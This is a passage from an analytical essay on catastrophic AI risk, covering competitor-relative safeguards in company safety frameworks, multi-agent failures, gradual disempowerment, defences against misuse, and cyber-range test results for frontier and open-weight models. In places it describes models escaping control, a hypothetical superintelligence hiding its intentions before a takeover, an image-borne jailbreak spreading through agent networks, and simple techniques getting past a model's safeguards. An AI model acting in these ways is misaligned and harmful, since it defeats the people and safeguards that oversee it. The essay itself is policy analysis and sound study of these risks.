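Several companies also let themselves relax their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker safeguards. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found explicit or implicit references to such comparisons in at least six of thirteen safety frameworks as of October 2025.

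Anthropic's version had grown broader. In 2023 its policy mentioned loosening restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 Anthropic could lower its own requirements if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. If Anthropic did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. The company replaced that policy in February 2026, so the clause reflects its reasoning in 2025 and may not match its current rules.

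OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has had a section on marginal risk since April 2025. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI said that before changing its requirements it would confirm that the risk landscape had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than those of the competitor that prompted the change. OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach in May 2026, but in August the company announced that it would revise the framework.

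In September 2025, Google removed a sentence from its safety policy that had made its adoption of safety measures depend partly on other organisations. The new version still allowed weaker security for models similar to less secure public ones.

OpenAI uses a fixed level to decide whether a model is dangerous, and a comparison with competitors to decide how much protection it needs. OpenAI and Anthropic both reason that if an attacker can already get the same help elsewhere, strict safeguards on one more model make little difference. Anthropic wrote that the extra risk from its model would be "small" in that case, and OpenAI wrote that a competitor's release would limit how much its safeguards could achieve. Williams and colleagues suspect that companies also worry about losing business, although none of the policies they read gives that reason.

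Their first objection is that a company can rarely be sure its competitor's model is as capable as its own and less protected. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet established whether the model had passed one of its own thresholds, so it would presumably find a rival's model even harder to judge. This objection is weaker for open-weight models, which anyone can test and whose safeguards users can remove.

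Even if a company had perfect information, an attacker might not know about the less protected model, might struggle to run it, or might do more damage with both models than with either alone. The companies' argument is weakest for loss of control. An attacker may need only one helpful model, so a second adds little, but every poorly controlled system is another opportunity for something to go wrong. If two such models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

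Williams and colleagues also share the Frontier Model Forum's concern about "risk creep". If ten companies in turn each accept a 5% rise in the total risk because 5% seems too small to matter, the total ends up 63% higher, even though no company has broken its own rule. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor only partly prevents this. If every company made the same promise, the rest could be only slightly more careful than the least careful one. Williams and colleagues doubt that a regulator would let an airline cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

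The companies are still right that safeguards on one model achieve less once people can download an equivalent. But the ability is no less dangerous. More people now have it, and any protection has to come mainly from somewhere other than the developers.

### Preparing during the lag

Toner draws that conclusion for misuse, and would use the lag as an "adaptation buffer" instead of trying to restrict access indefinitely. She compares lasting restrictions to controlling uranium if the amount needed for a bomb, and the enrichment it required, fell every year. Inspectors could begin by watching a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Restrictions on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more intrusive and less effective. She writes that something that needed a world-class computing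 cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later.

She is just as critical of supporters of open models who stop once they have shown that permanent restriction would fail, because the attacks would still be possible and society would need some other protection. She suggests building the newest models' abilities into widely used defensive software before attackers have them, and planning how an economy would recover from a major cyberattack.

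In Toner's account, the buffer begins when people can clearly foresee what attackers will be able to do, which may be before any model can do it. This makes forecasting valuable. Suppose the water suppliers need three years for their repairs and the ability will spread 2.6 years after it first appears. If they start when it appears, they finish about five months late. If tests make the danger clear a year earlier and they start then, they finish seven months early. But if a rich competitor matches the first model within five months and publishes the weights, even a year's warning leaves them far too little time. Toner is also pessimistic about a world facing several new threats at once.

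Pilz and colleagues call the same interval a "critical period" and also want governments to use it. They suggest requiring the leading developers to share what they learn about dangerous abilities, and controlling laboratory equipment and synthetic DNA so that knowledge from a model isn't enough on its own. They argue that a careful company might recognise that nobody can control its model and decide not to deploy it, but falling costs would eventually allow someone less careful to build one.

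### Whether the threshold stays where it is

If adaptation works, it also complicates the idea that danger is an absolute level. Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given degree of spread. The same unaltered model can then be catastrophic one year and a nuisance a few years later, because the ability needed to cause a catastrophe rises while a threshold defined by what a model can do stays fixed.

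The cost formula can include improving defences. Suppose that defences double the amount an attacker would have to spend on a model for the same effect every year. If the cost of a fixed ability falls sixfold a year, the attacker's net gain is only threefold, and the wait for the developer with $5 million goes from 2.6 years back up to 4.2. If defences improved sixfold a year, that developer would never catch up. The doubling is an invented figure, and defences could weaken for a while if companies connect vulnerable systems to the internet faster than they repair them.

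The rate must also differ between fields. A software company can send a patch to millions of computers in a day. Biology may be much less favourable to defenders, and Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein model could easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. In such a field the dangerous level might hardly rise, and cheaper models would reach it roughly as soon as falling costs allow. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to restrict the spread of such abilities, and should prepare the means to do so before they know which abilities those will be.

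## The case that wide deployment matters more than high capability

Some researchers think the greater danger lies in how many AI systems people use, how much those systems control and how they affect one another, rather than in what a single model can do. On this view, a catastrophe could come from a large number of ordinary systems, none of which would worry a tester who examined it alone. Much of the risk would then remain even if the leading developers were careful, because it comes from how everyone else uses AI.

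### What small models can already do

The simplest version of this view concerns people who want to misuse cheap models. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), who works at the American policy research organisation RAND, used test results for more than 5,000 open-weight language models to measure how quickly small models are improving. Puri averaged each model's scores on six tests of skills such as mathematics and following instructions. The size a model needed to average 35% fell roughly tenfold in a year. That was a respectable score, since the best model averaged only 52%.

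Puri then estimated how much computation four kinds of attack would take using models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which can increasingly run on consumer hardware. One simulation copied a network of 13,000 automated accounts that posted about 65,000 divisive tweets around the Brexit referendum. Another sent deceptive emails to about 1,000 employees, the scale of a 2015 fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million. In the third, a model held a telephone conversation in a cloned voice, with a second or two to produce each reply. The fourth generated about 100,000 fake nude images for blackmail. Puri varied the model sizes and message lengths, and raised his upper estimates tenfold to cover tasks he might have missed. Even so, ten V100s, an old Nvidia data-centre chip, would be enough for any of the attacks. He puts their second-hand price at a few thousand dollars.

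Puri's figures only partly support his further claim that ordinary business and scientific work needs more computation than any of these attacks, so that a limit strict enough to stop the attacks would stop legitimate work too. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or short piece of text, that it produces. The smallest version of his tweet campaign has 50,000 posts of 50 tokens each, written by a model with 2 billion parameters, which comes to 10^16 operations. But he estimates that a day's transcription for a 20-person call centre takes at most 10^14 operations, and a day's screening of a company's email for phishing at most 10^15. Other work he measured, such as training a recommendation system, needs far more than 10^16, so a strict limit would still disrupt some legitimate users.

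The estimates show that the attacks would be cheap, but not that anyone would fall for them. For evidence that people would, Puri relies on experiments with human participants. By his account, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that open models with only 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a "human control group" and as persuasive as many larger models. He doesn't explain what the control group did. If its members wrote their own arguments, the result is striking, but if they read no message, it shows only that the models' messages had some effect. The comparison with larger models matters more here because it suggests that a propagandist with a cheap model gives up little persuasive power, at least in a single message. In other experiments Puri cites, people identified fake faces from a model with under a billion parameters only about 60% of the time, when guessing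 would give 50%, and did about as well with fake voices.

Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models to the leaderboard's tests, and that nobody has fully shown that models this small could carry out the campaigns. The kind of harm he studied is a more basic limit on what his findings show about catastrophe. The Brexit accounts and the Ubiquiti fraud both predate modern language models, so small models mainly make such attacks cheaper and therefore probably more common. He cites FBI figures that put losses from this type of email fraud at $2.9 billion in 2023. Few people would call that a catastrophe, and it wouldn't qualify as one under California's SB 53, whose $1 billion threshold applies only to losses from a single incident.

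### Why numbers alone are not enough

A large total of harm can fall short of a catastrophe if it is spread across many separate incidents. Suppose organisations run a million AI systems, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a serious incident. If the incidents are independent, there will be about one a year on average. More than a third of years will have none, and the chance of ten or more in any given year is about one in nine million.

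Now suppose that all the systems run on the same model, which has a hidden flaw, and that each year there is a one-in-a-million chance that something triggers the flaw everywhere. The average is still one failure a year, because a million failures times a one-in-a-million chance is one, but now either all the systems fail together or none do. If each failure costs $2,000, a bad year costs perhaps $10,000 when failures are independent and $2 billion when the flaw is shared. A single system has the same failure rate in both cases, so testing systems one at a time can't distinguish a manageable risk from a catastrophic one.

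One in a million is also too low an estimate if somebody is looking for the flaw. An attacker who finds it can use it on every system that runs the model, and has more reason to search when a million organisations depend on that model.

Failures can spread even without a shared flaw. Suppose that each failure causes r further failures on average. As long as r is below 1, a single initial failure leads to an expected total of

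1 / (1 − r)

failures. The total is 2 when r is 0.5 and 100 when r is 0.99. If r is above 1, the failures can keep multiplying until they run out of systems to reach or somebody stops them. A modest increase in how much systems rely on one another can therefore turn a local problem into a general one.

The harm from many simultaneous failures depends on what the systems control and whether people have a fallback. If a million shopping assistants stopped working for an afternoon, it would be a nuisance rather than a catastrophe. A hospital whose system fails can send patients to a nearby hospital, unless that hospital's system has failed too.

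### Shared flaws and chain reactions

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest treatment of such failures. It argues that if leading models stay too expensive for more than a few developers to build, large numbers of agents will run on a few similar models. Those agents will share biases and security weaknesses, so one attack or unexpected event could affect them all. Agents also act on one another's outputs, often faster than a person could intervene, so mistakes by some can spread to others.

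On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading rose to almost eight times the previous day's volume. Later studies concluded that high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances in the market, but did not cause it. Hammond and colleagues point out that many programs may sell at once because they use similar strategies and respond to the same signals. None of the programs involved in 2010 would count as advanced AI today. They were dangerous because they were fast, similar to one another, and authorized to trade without human approval. The crash was a financial shock, not a catastrophe, and exchanges were able to halt trading.

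Language models can also pass on a fault that an attacker has planted. Hammond and colleagues describe work by Gu and colleagues (2024) on networks of up to a million agents, in which a single doctored image made one agent ignore its safeguards and pass the problem on in routine exchanges. The number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. Here r is above 1, so the number of affected agents grows at each step. If it doubles each time, for example, twenty steps are enough to reach a million.

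Agents can also fail together when each does what its developer intended. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that was already outdated, on American rules for letting emergency vehicles pass, and another on Indian rules. The first learned to pull over to the right and the second to the left. When the two had to make way together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without the special training. They failed because they were different, which complicates Hammond and colleagues' suggestion to protect against shared flaws by using a greater variety of models.

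These examples need very little capability, but they are small or confined to experiments. Hammond and colleagues say that many of the risks they describe apply to simpler systems, but that the effects are most severe with increasingly autonomous and powerful agents. So a weak system can take part in a chain reaction, but the severity of the outcome probably depends on what the systems can do and what people allow them to do.

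### Damage that accumulates

Harm can also build up over years. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. The *decisive* route is an abrupt, large-scale event, usually caused by an uncontrollable superintelligent system. The *accumulative* route is a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which many minor emissions add up to a major problem.

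Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made it hard to know what is true, and constant surveillance has made people afraid to speak freely. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Criminals have taken over insecure household devices and use them to attack infrastructure. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and the economic crisis leads to riots. People no longer trust official information, which makes it harder to restore order. Governments are too occupied at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society might have survived any one of these problems, but each makes it harder to recover from the others.

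She says that no single AI application in the scenario poses an immediate existential threat, but the scenario includes a cyberattack on three continents' power grids, which would be a catastrophe by most published definitions. It also includes laboratories with minimal expertise using AI to make deadlier pathogens. Such abilities may be cheap and common by 2040, but they are well above anything in Puri's simulations. Someone who believes in absolute thresholds could say that the scenario's world crossed several of them years earlier.

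The accumulative route does not strictly need such a capable trigger. Kasirzadeh allows for outside events to put further stress on a society that AI has already weakened, so a war or natural disaster might start the collapse. The AI systems could then be quite ordinary, but it would be much harder to say how far AI was responsible, or to know in advance that the danger was growing.

She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread, but little evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most of those economies later recovered. Small harms add up to a collapse only if they arrive faster than people repair them.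 A society that loses 3% of its ability to cope each year and restores the same amount doesn't get weaker, however many disruptions there are.

### Losing influence without an accident

The accumulating harm may not even look like damage. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future while every AI system does roughly what its owner wants. Their argument runs as follows:

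1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems depend on human work and cooperation.
2. AI becomes a better or cheaper substitute for people in one role after another. Companies and governments that keep humans in charge fall behind those that don't.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to look after them.
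4. Losses in one area cause losses in others. Companies that grow rich from automation can use the money to influence laws, for example, and those laws can make them richer.
5. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and may even struggle to meet their basic needs.

States funded by oil revenue are a partial precedent for the third step. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments that don't depend on taxing their citizens tend to be less responsive to them. A state that drew most of its income from AI companies might also become less responsive, and it would need fewer human officials, soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Paying everyone a basic income would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a state that had less need of their taxes and labor.

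This route requires no incident at any step, so the calculation about a million systems does not capture it, and a law like SB 53 would have no incidents to count. If people gave up 3% of their remaining decisions each year and never took any back, after fifty years they would be making about 22% of the decisions they started with.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might not stop delegating to AI even if they noticed the problem, because the benefits go to whoever delegates, and a country that held back might lose ground to others that did not. They think intervention is still possible, and suggest measuring AI's share of the economy and requiring human oversight of critical decisions, but they expect strong pressure to evade such limits. Their argument is plausible but mostly theoretical. It explains how the incentives could work, but does not establish how strong they are or whether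 voters would tolerate the process for decades.

The danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe also requires highly capable AI, though not necessarily the most capable models of the time. They assume no sudden jump in what AI can do, but they do assume that machines can compete with people in almost all of society's functions. No collection of today's small models comes close to that.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) argues that gradual accounts of AI risk, including those of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. If progress stopped before AI could do most human work, Kulveit and colleagues' argument for gradual disempowerment would not get past its second step. Kasirzadeh's argument would be weakened less, because propaganda, surveillance and fraud could all spread further using existing methods.

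### Authority tends to go to the most capable systems

Each of these routes requires more than a large number of systems. The systems must share a flaw, depend on one another closely enough for failures to spread, or cause harm that builds up faster than people can undo it. They must also have some control over things that matter. People who focus on frontier models can reasonably reply that the systems with the most authority may also be the most capable. A company choosing a system to manage its investments, or a government choosing one to help run a power grid, will usually want the best one available.

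Kulveit and colleagues partly support this reply, since they expect the pressure on companies to hand over decisions to grow as AI becomes more capable. Hammond and colleagues do too, because the few shared models in their argument are the leading ones. If a million businesses depend on one company's leading model, it is both a frontier model and the most widely deployed. That company could fix a shared flaw for all its customers at once, or introduce one with a bad update, so its care matters a great deal. Swarms of frontier agents would combine high capability with large numbers more directly.

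The connection is only a tendency, though. People also choose systems because they are cheap, fast or able to run without sending private data to another company. The trading programs of 2010 had authority because they were fast. Organisations often keep software long after better software is available, particularly when replacing it would be expensive or risky. A bank might adopt a leading model to approve payments, build its procedures around it and still be using it five years later, when it is no longer a frontier model and its developer might have stopped fixing its flaws.

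Fraud and propaganda are a further exception, because a criminal needs nobody's permission to run a small model. But the evidence that harms could be catastrophic is weakest for these two. For the other routes, regulators would need to know which models people rely on for important decisions and how hard those models would be to replace. The EU's AI Act takes the number of users into account, which is a start, but a model used by a few hundred people who run power stations could be more dangerous than one with millions of users.

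## The case that defences and practical obstacles decide the outcome

Someone who downloads a model that can attack a web browser still has to lead victims to the attack, avoid detection and do lasting damage before anyone repairs the flaw. Someone who learns from a model how to make a pathogen still has to obtain materials, work with laboratory equipment and spread the result. Some researchers think that these later stages decide whether a catastrophe happens, and that neither the newest models nor older ones are catastrophic in themselves.

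Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the view its best-known form in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too. Against catastrophic risks they mainly recommend *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They say they are describing the median outcome, and they give no probabilities. The essay therefore offers limited reassurance about catastrophe, because the median outcome could be mild even if a disaster had a 5% chance of happening.

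### Attackers, defenders and older tools

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies have to build products and reorganise work before they benefit. They don't think attackers face the same delay, because a criminal doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. They made this point in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Their argument about misuse depends on the *offence-defence balance*, meaning whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability, and on how well society prepares.

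The evidence for this case comes mostly from software security. Fuzzers are programs that feed software unexpected inputs until something breaks. Anyone can download them, and for years they have found flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders have used them well, partly because they have deeper access than attackers to the systems they test. When worms spread across the early internet and did billions of dollars in damage, the lasting response was better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, rather than restrictions on access to computers.

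This history shows that a superhuman tool available to everyone does not necessarily favour attackers. But a fuzzer usually finds only the flaw, and an expert then has to turn it into a working attack. Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 can do both, which removes that obstacle. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that earlier transitions were painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

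### How obstacles multiply

An attack with several stages fails if any stage fails. Suppose a group has a 20% chance of getting through each of five independent stages. It succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts. If a model makes one stage certain, the overall chance of success rises fivefold, to one in 625, but the attack will still almost certainly fail. A test that measured only the stage where the model helps would show a jump from 20% to 100% and make the danger look much greater than it is.

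The stages of a real attack aren't independent, because a well-organised group will probably do better at all of them. But the example shows how people can accept alarming test results and still expect few successful attacks.

### Six steps for judging what a model adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this kind of reasoning into a procedure for estimating the marginal risk of open-weight models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. The steps can be illustrated with a criminal group that has no expert hackers and wants to steal a hospital's patient files.

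1. *Specify the threat.* The group uses GLM-5.3 to build a web page that takes files from the computer of anyone who opens it. Researchers at Epoch AI built such a page for the Firefox browser, according to Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*
2. *Estimate the risk without open models.* Criminals can already steal hospital files by other means. Most successful attacks use known flaws that nobody has repaired, according to an opinion article, The Indian Express' *The fear around Mythos is also self-serving AI hype*.
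3. *Examine existing defences.* Browser developers send out repairs, and a hospital can keep patient files off the computers that staff use for the web.
4. *Look for evidence of added risk.* Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques. They judge that the model significantly increases what malicious actors can do. An estimate of how many more hospitals would lose files is still missing.
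5. *Ask how hard the added risk is to defend against.* Firefox's developers can search their own code with the same model. A hospital with old, custom-built software may have nobody who could do that.
6. *State the uncertainties and assumptions.* The group has to be able to run the model and get staff to open the page before the hospital installs a repair.

The second and third steps leave out open models altogether, so the baseline doesn't move when developers release more of them.

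When Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to earlier research, they found too little evidence to say how much open models added to risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Studies that seemed to disagree had often examined different steps under different assumptions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives, and that a comparison at release can't establish how much harm will follow, since later fine-tuning can weaken a model's protections further. The lack of evidence for added risk is therefore a poor reason to think the added risk is small.

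### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Once people know which stages an attack needs, they can decide where to interfere. Bernardi and colleagues divide the options into measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it, or remedy its effects. In the hospital example, police who arrest the group help avoid the attack, and an updated browser defends against it. If the attack succeeds, backups and an agreement to send patients elsewhere remedy some of the damage.

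Kapoor and Narayanan suggest similar measures for biology, including screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking who has access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI to find gaps in the controls. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. Educated Guesswork's *AI security policy* likewise argues that policy has to deal with the effects of misuse, because sophisticated users can avoid safeguards by running open models without restrictions.

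Bernardi and colleagues also apply their categories to loss of control, using AI decision-makers as their example. Thallam extends the defence argument to loss of control in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (2026). He argues that recent failures in AI companies' tests came from faulty test environments, which long-standing security standards could have prevented, and not from models outsmarting the people overseeing them.

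Kapoor and Narayanan think resilience is more reliable than limiting who has capable models, because such limits depend on a single barrier. One technical breakthrough that made training cheaper could break that barrier and leave a society that relied on it badly prepared. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run. They also concede that resilience requires money and cooperation from many institutions, and that the US federal government has a poor record of organising either. So they show what defences could do if people built them, but not that people will build them.

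### Lambert's prediction about an open Mythos

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and often defends open models, applied this outlook to an open model at the level of Mythos Preview in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (April 2026). He thought such a model was harder to judge than earlier scares, because the weakness of computer systems was far more tangible than a hypothetical biological risk.

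By the autumn he was more confident. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He expected that cybersecurity incidents would clearly have increased, but that this would have looked "more like an acceleration than a step change in risk".

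Lambert says the people warning about open models have in effect made a falsifiable prediction that current open models will cripple computer infrastructure and cause harms not seen before. He expects this prediction to fail.

The evidence from GLM-5.3 covers only one quiet month, and it bears only indirectly on what a leak in April would have done. By the time Z.ai published the weights, Anthropic's partners had spent months using Mythos Preview to find flaws. A leak in April would have given attackers that ability before most of this work was done.

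After a surge of serious software flaws in October, Lambert returned to the claim. He largely stood by it but said he was "nervous" and not a security expert. He regretted leaving "fine" so vague. He had meant an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and he conceded that the word understates this for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period. He also gave more credit to those in AI safety who had spoken of a new era of instability without exaggerating. He wrote that the worst effects had so far been limited to companies running large digital products, but that this could change.

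His distinction between an acceleration and a step change depends on how much defenders can handle, because a steady acceleration can have a sudden effect once it exceeds their capacity. If security teams can deal with 300 serious incidents a year, they can manage a rise from 100 to 200 with more effort, but after a second doubling to 400, unrepaired damage piles up.

### Where the obstacles might fail

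Defenders usually learn from attacks, but for some attacks that would be too late. If a model removes one of five obstacles to starting a pandemic, and 100 groups then each have a one in 625 chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 3% to about 15%. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* distinguishes criminal hacking, which society can respond to after it happens, from a takeover by a superintelligent system, which would hide its intentions until it was ready. Someone can therefore accept the case for defences against hackers but reject it for takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor would not make an exception for takeover, because they consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive it, an incoherent idea.

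The number of groups may not stay fixed either. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, people who want to commit a biological attack rarely have the expertise and resources for it, but widespread access to AI could mean that more of them do. *How to solve AI biosecurity* adds that the institutions meant to prevent such attacks have assumed that expertise is rare and slow to acquire.

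AI might also help at every stage. If it raised the group's chance from 20% to 60% at each of the five, the chance of complete success would rise from about one in 3,000 to one in 13. This is the most serious objection, because it accepts that obstacles matter but denies that they will stay in place. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* takes it furthest. It forecasts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that claims about what it can't do will be irrelevant. Even if that forecast is wrong, AI might give more modest help, such as planning purchases and explaining why an experiment failed. Software stages are probably the easiest to automate, while buying controlled materials and handling them safely should remain harder for longer.

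Defences also vary widely, and an attacker can choose the weakest target. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as badly defended. Another opinion article, *Mythos shows that in age of AI, no system is safe* in The Indian Express, notes that Anthropic's restricted programme included roughly 50 organisations and mostly protected widely used software from well-funded companies, leaving old, custom and underfunded systems largely untouched. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* argues that open models give defenders the same class of tools as attackers. Hugging Face has an interest in this conclusion because it distributes open models. A free model is also of little use to a hospital with no security staff. Weak defences at several power companies might lead to a catastrophe, though even thousands of poorly defended small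 websites would not.

The evidence from software may not carry over to biology. Kapoor and Narayanan say the same analysis applies, because a biological attack depends on materials, equipment and tacit know-how, meaning skill learned through practice. These obstacles are a reason to expect fewer attempts to succeed than in hacking. But the victims of a successful attack can't be repaired the way software can, so defenders would have to rely mostly on prevention, whereas with fuzzers and worms they relied mainly on repair.

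### What should change each side's mind

The two sides should respond to different observations.

| Question | Against the defence view | Against its critics |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Attackers use open models to shut down essential services for weeks, including at organisations that repaired known flaws promptly | Such models circulate for years, criminals use them heavily, and essential services keep running |
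| Biology | Novices with AI complete most of the practical stages in controlled trials | Novices with the best available AI keep failing at the practical stages |
| Automated obstacles | One system carries out stages that used to require several kinds of expert | Models keep improving at single stages while complete attacks stay rare and difficult |

Lambert's distinction between technology companies that "need to work extra hard" and public infrastructure that is "actually going down" fits the first row. The public record could settle much of that question within a few years if victims report attacks and investigators can identify the attackers' tools.

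Waiting to see whether an attack happens is a worse test in biology, because a long period without one would be likely even if the danger were real. Controlled trials are more informative, and researchers have already run one with novices in a laboratory. Someone who accepts a good trial's result for today's models could still reasonably ask for a repeat with the next ones.

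## How close open-weight and older models come in cyberattack tests

Whether attackers could use open models to shut down essential services depends partly on how well those models can hack. Government institutes, security firms and rival developers have tested this. Claude Mythos Preview is a useful comparison because Anthropic considered its hacking ability too dangerous for general release.

### What Mythos Preview could do in April

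Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, together with Project Glasswing, its restricted programme for defenders. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reported that Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months.

An *exploit* is code that turns a software flaw into a working attack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, most of which measure how well models build exploits, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the security firm XBOW found that Mythos Preview was also better at finding flaws, missing 42% fewer than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two months earlier.

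AISI, the British institute, tested whether Mythos Preview could sustain a longer attack. It uses *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to complete a chain of steps. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. An early version of Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and the version that Anthropic gave its partners did so in 6 of 10. The later version was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

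Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reported in May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. So within weeks, Anthropic was no longer the only company whose model could do this.

### AISI's comparison in July

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The first part of the comparison used 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and attacks on websites. Eighteen suited people with technical training but little hacking experience, eight called for more than ten years' experience, and the rest fell in between. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

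GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty. It also matched OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. Both of those closed models were four months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. Both open-weight models matched the same closed models when AISI used a larger set of 96 tasks and allowed twenty times as many tokens.

The second part used the cyber ranges, with ten runs per model and up to 100 million tokens per run. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, had got about as far. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking. AISI puts the two models' overall lag at four to seven months, but V4-Pro's lag on this long attack must have been more than seven.

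AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap seems to have narrowed, though two models are a small sample. AISI also treats the ranges as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them, and it can't tell whether a stalled model lacks the skill for the next step or has lost track of its plan.

The open models were cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make 71 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, there would be about an even chance that at least one would succeed. But if V4-Pro lacked a skill that one of the steps required, all 71 would fail. On a real network, each failure would also give defenders another chance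 to notice the intruder.

AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because its staff did not try to adapt the tests to get the best results from them. The ranges are also easier than many real networks, because nobody is defending them and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. That applies to every model, so it casts more doubt on what the models could do to a well-defended company than on the lag between them.

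In the same month, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combined several hacking tests and also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6. But in its detailed results, GLM-5.2 scored well below Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, with 21.4% against 57.2%. This Carnegie Mellon University benchmark gives models 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web code and awards credit for each stage of an exploit they achieve.

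A four-month lag therefore means that in June an open model was as good as the leading models had been in February. It could still be far behind the leaders of June, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made an unusually large jump in between. Open models might also need more than four months to reach those leaders, and AISI warned that its results did not predict whether open models would make a similar jump.

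### Kimi K3 completes the long attack once

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

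One success in ten attempts is too little data to tell how reliable K3 is. The result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to 40%. But the one success shows that K3 could complete the whole attack, about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

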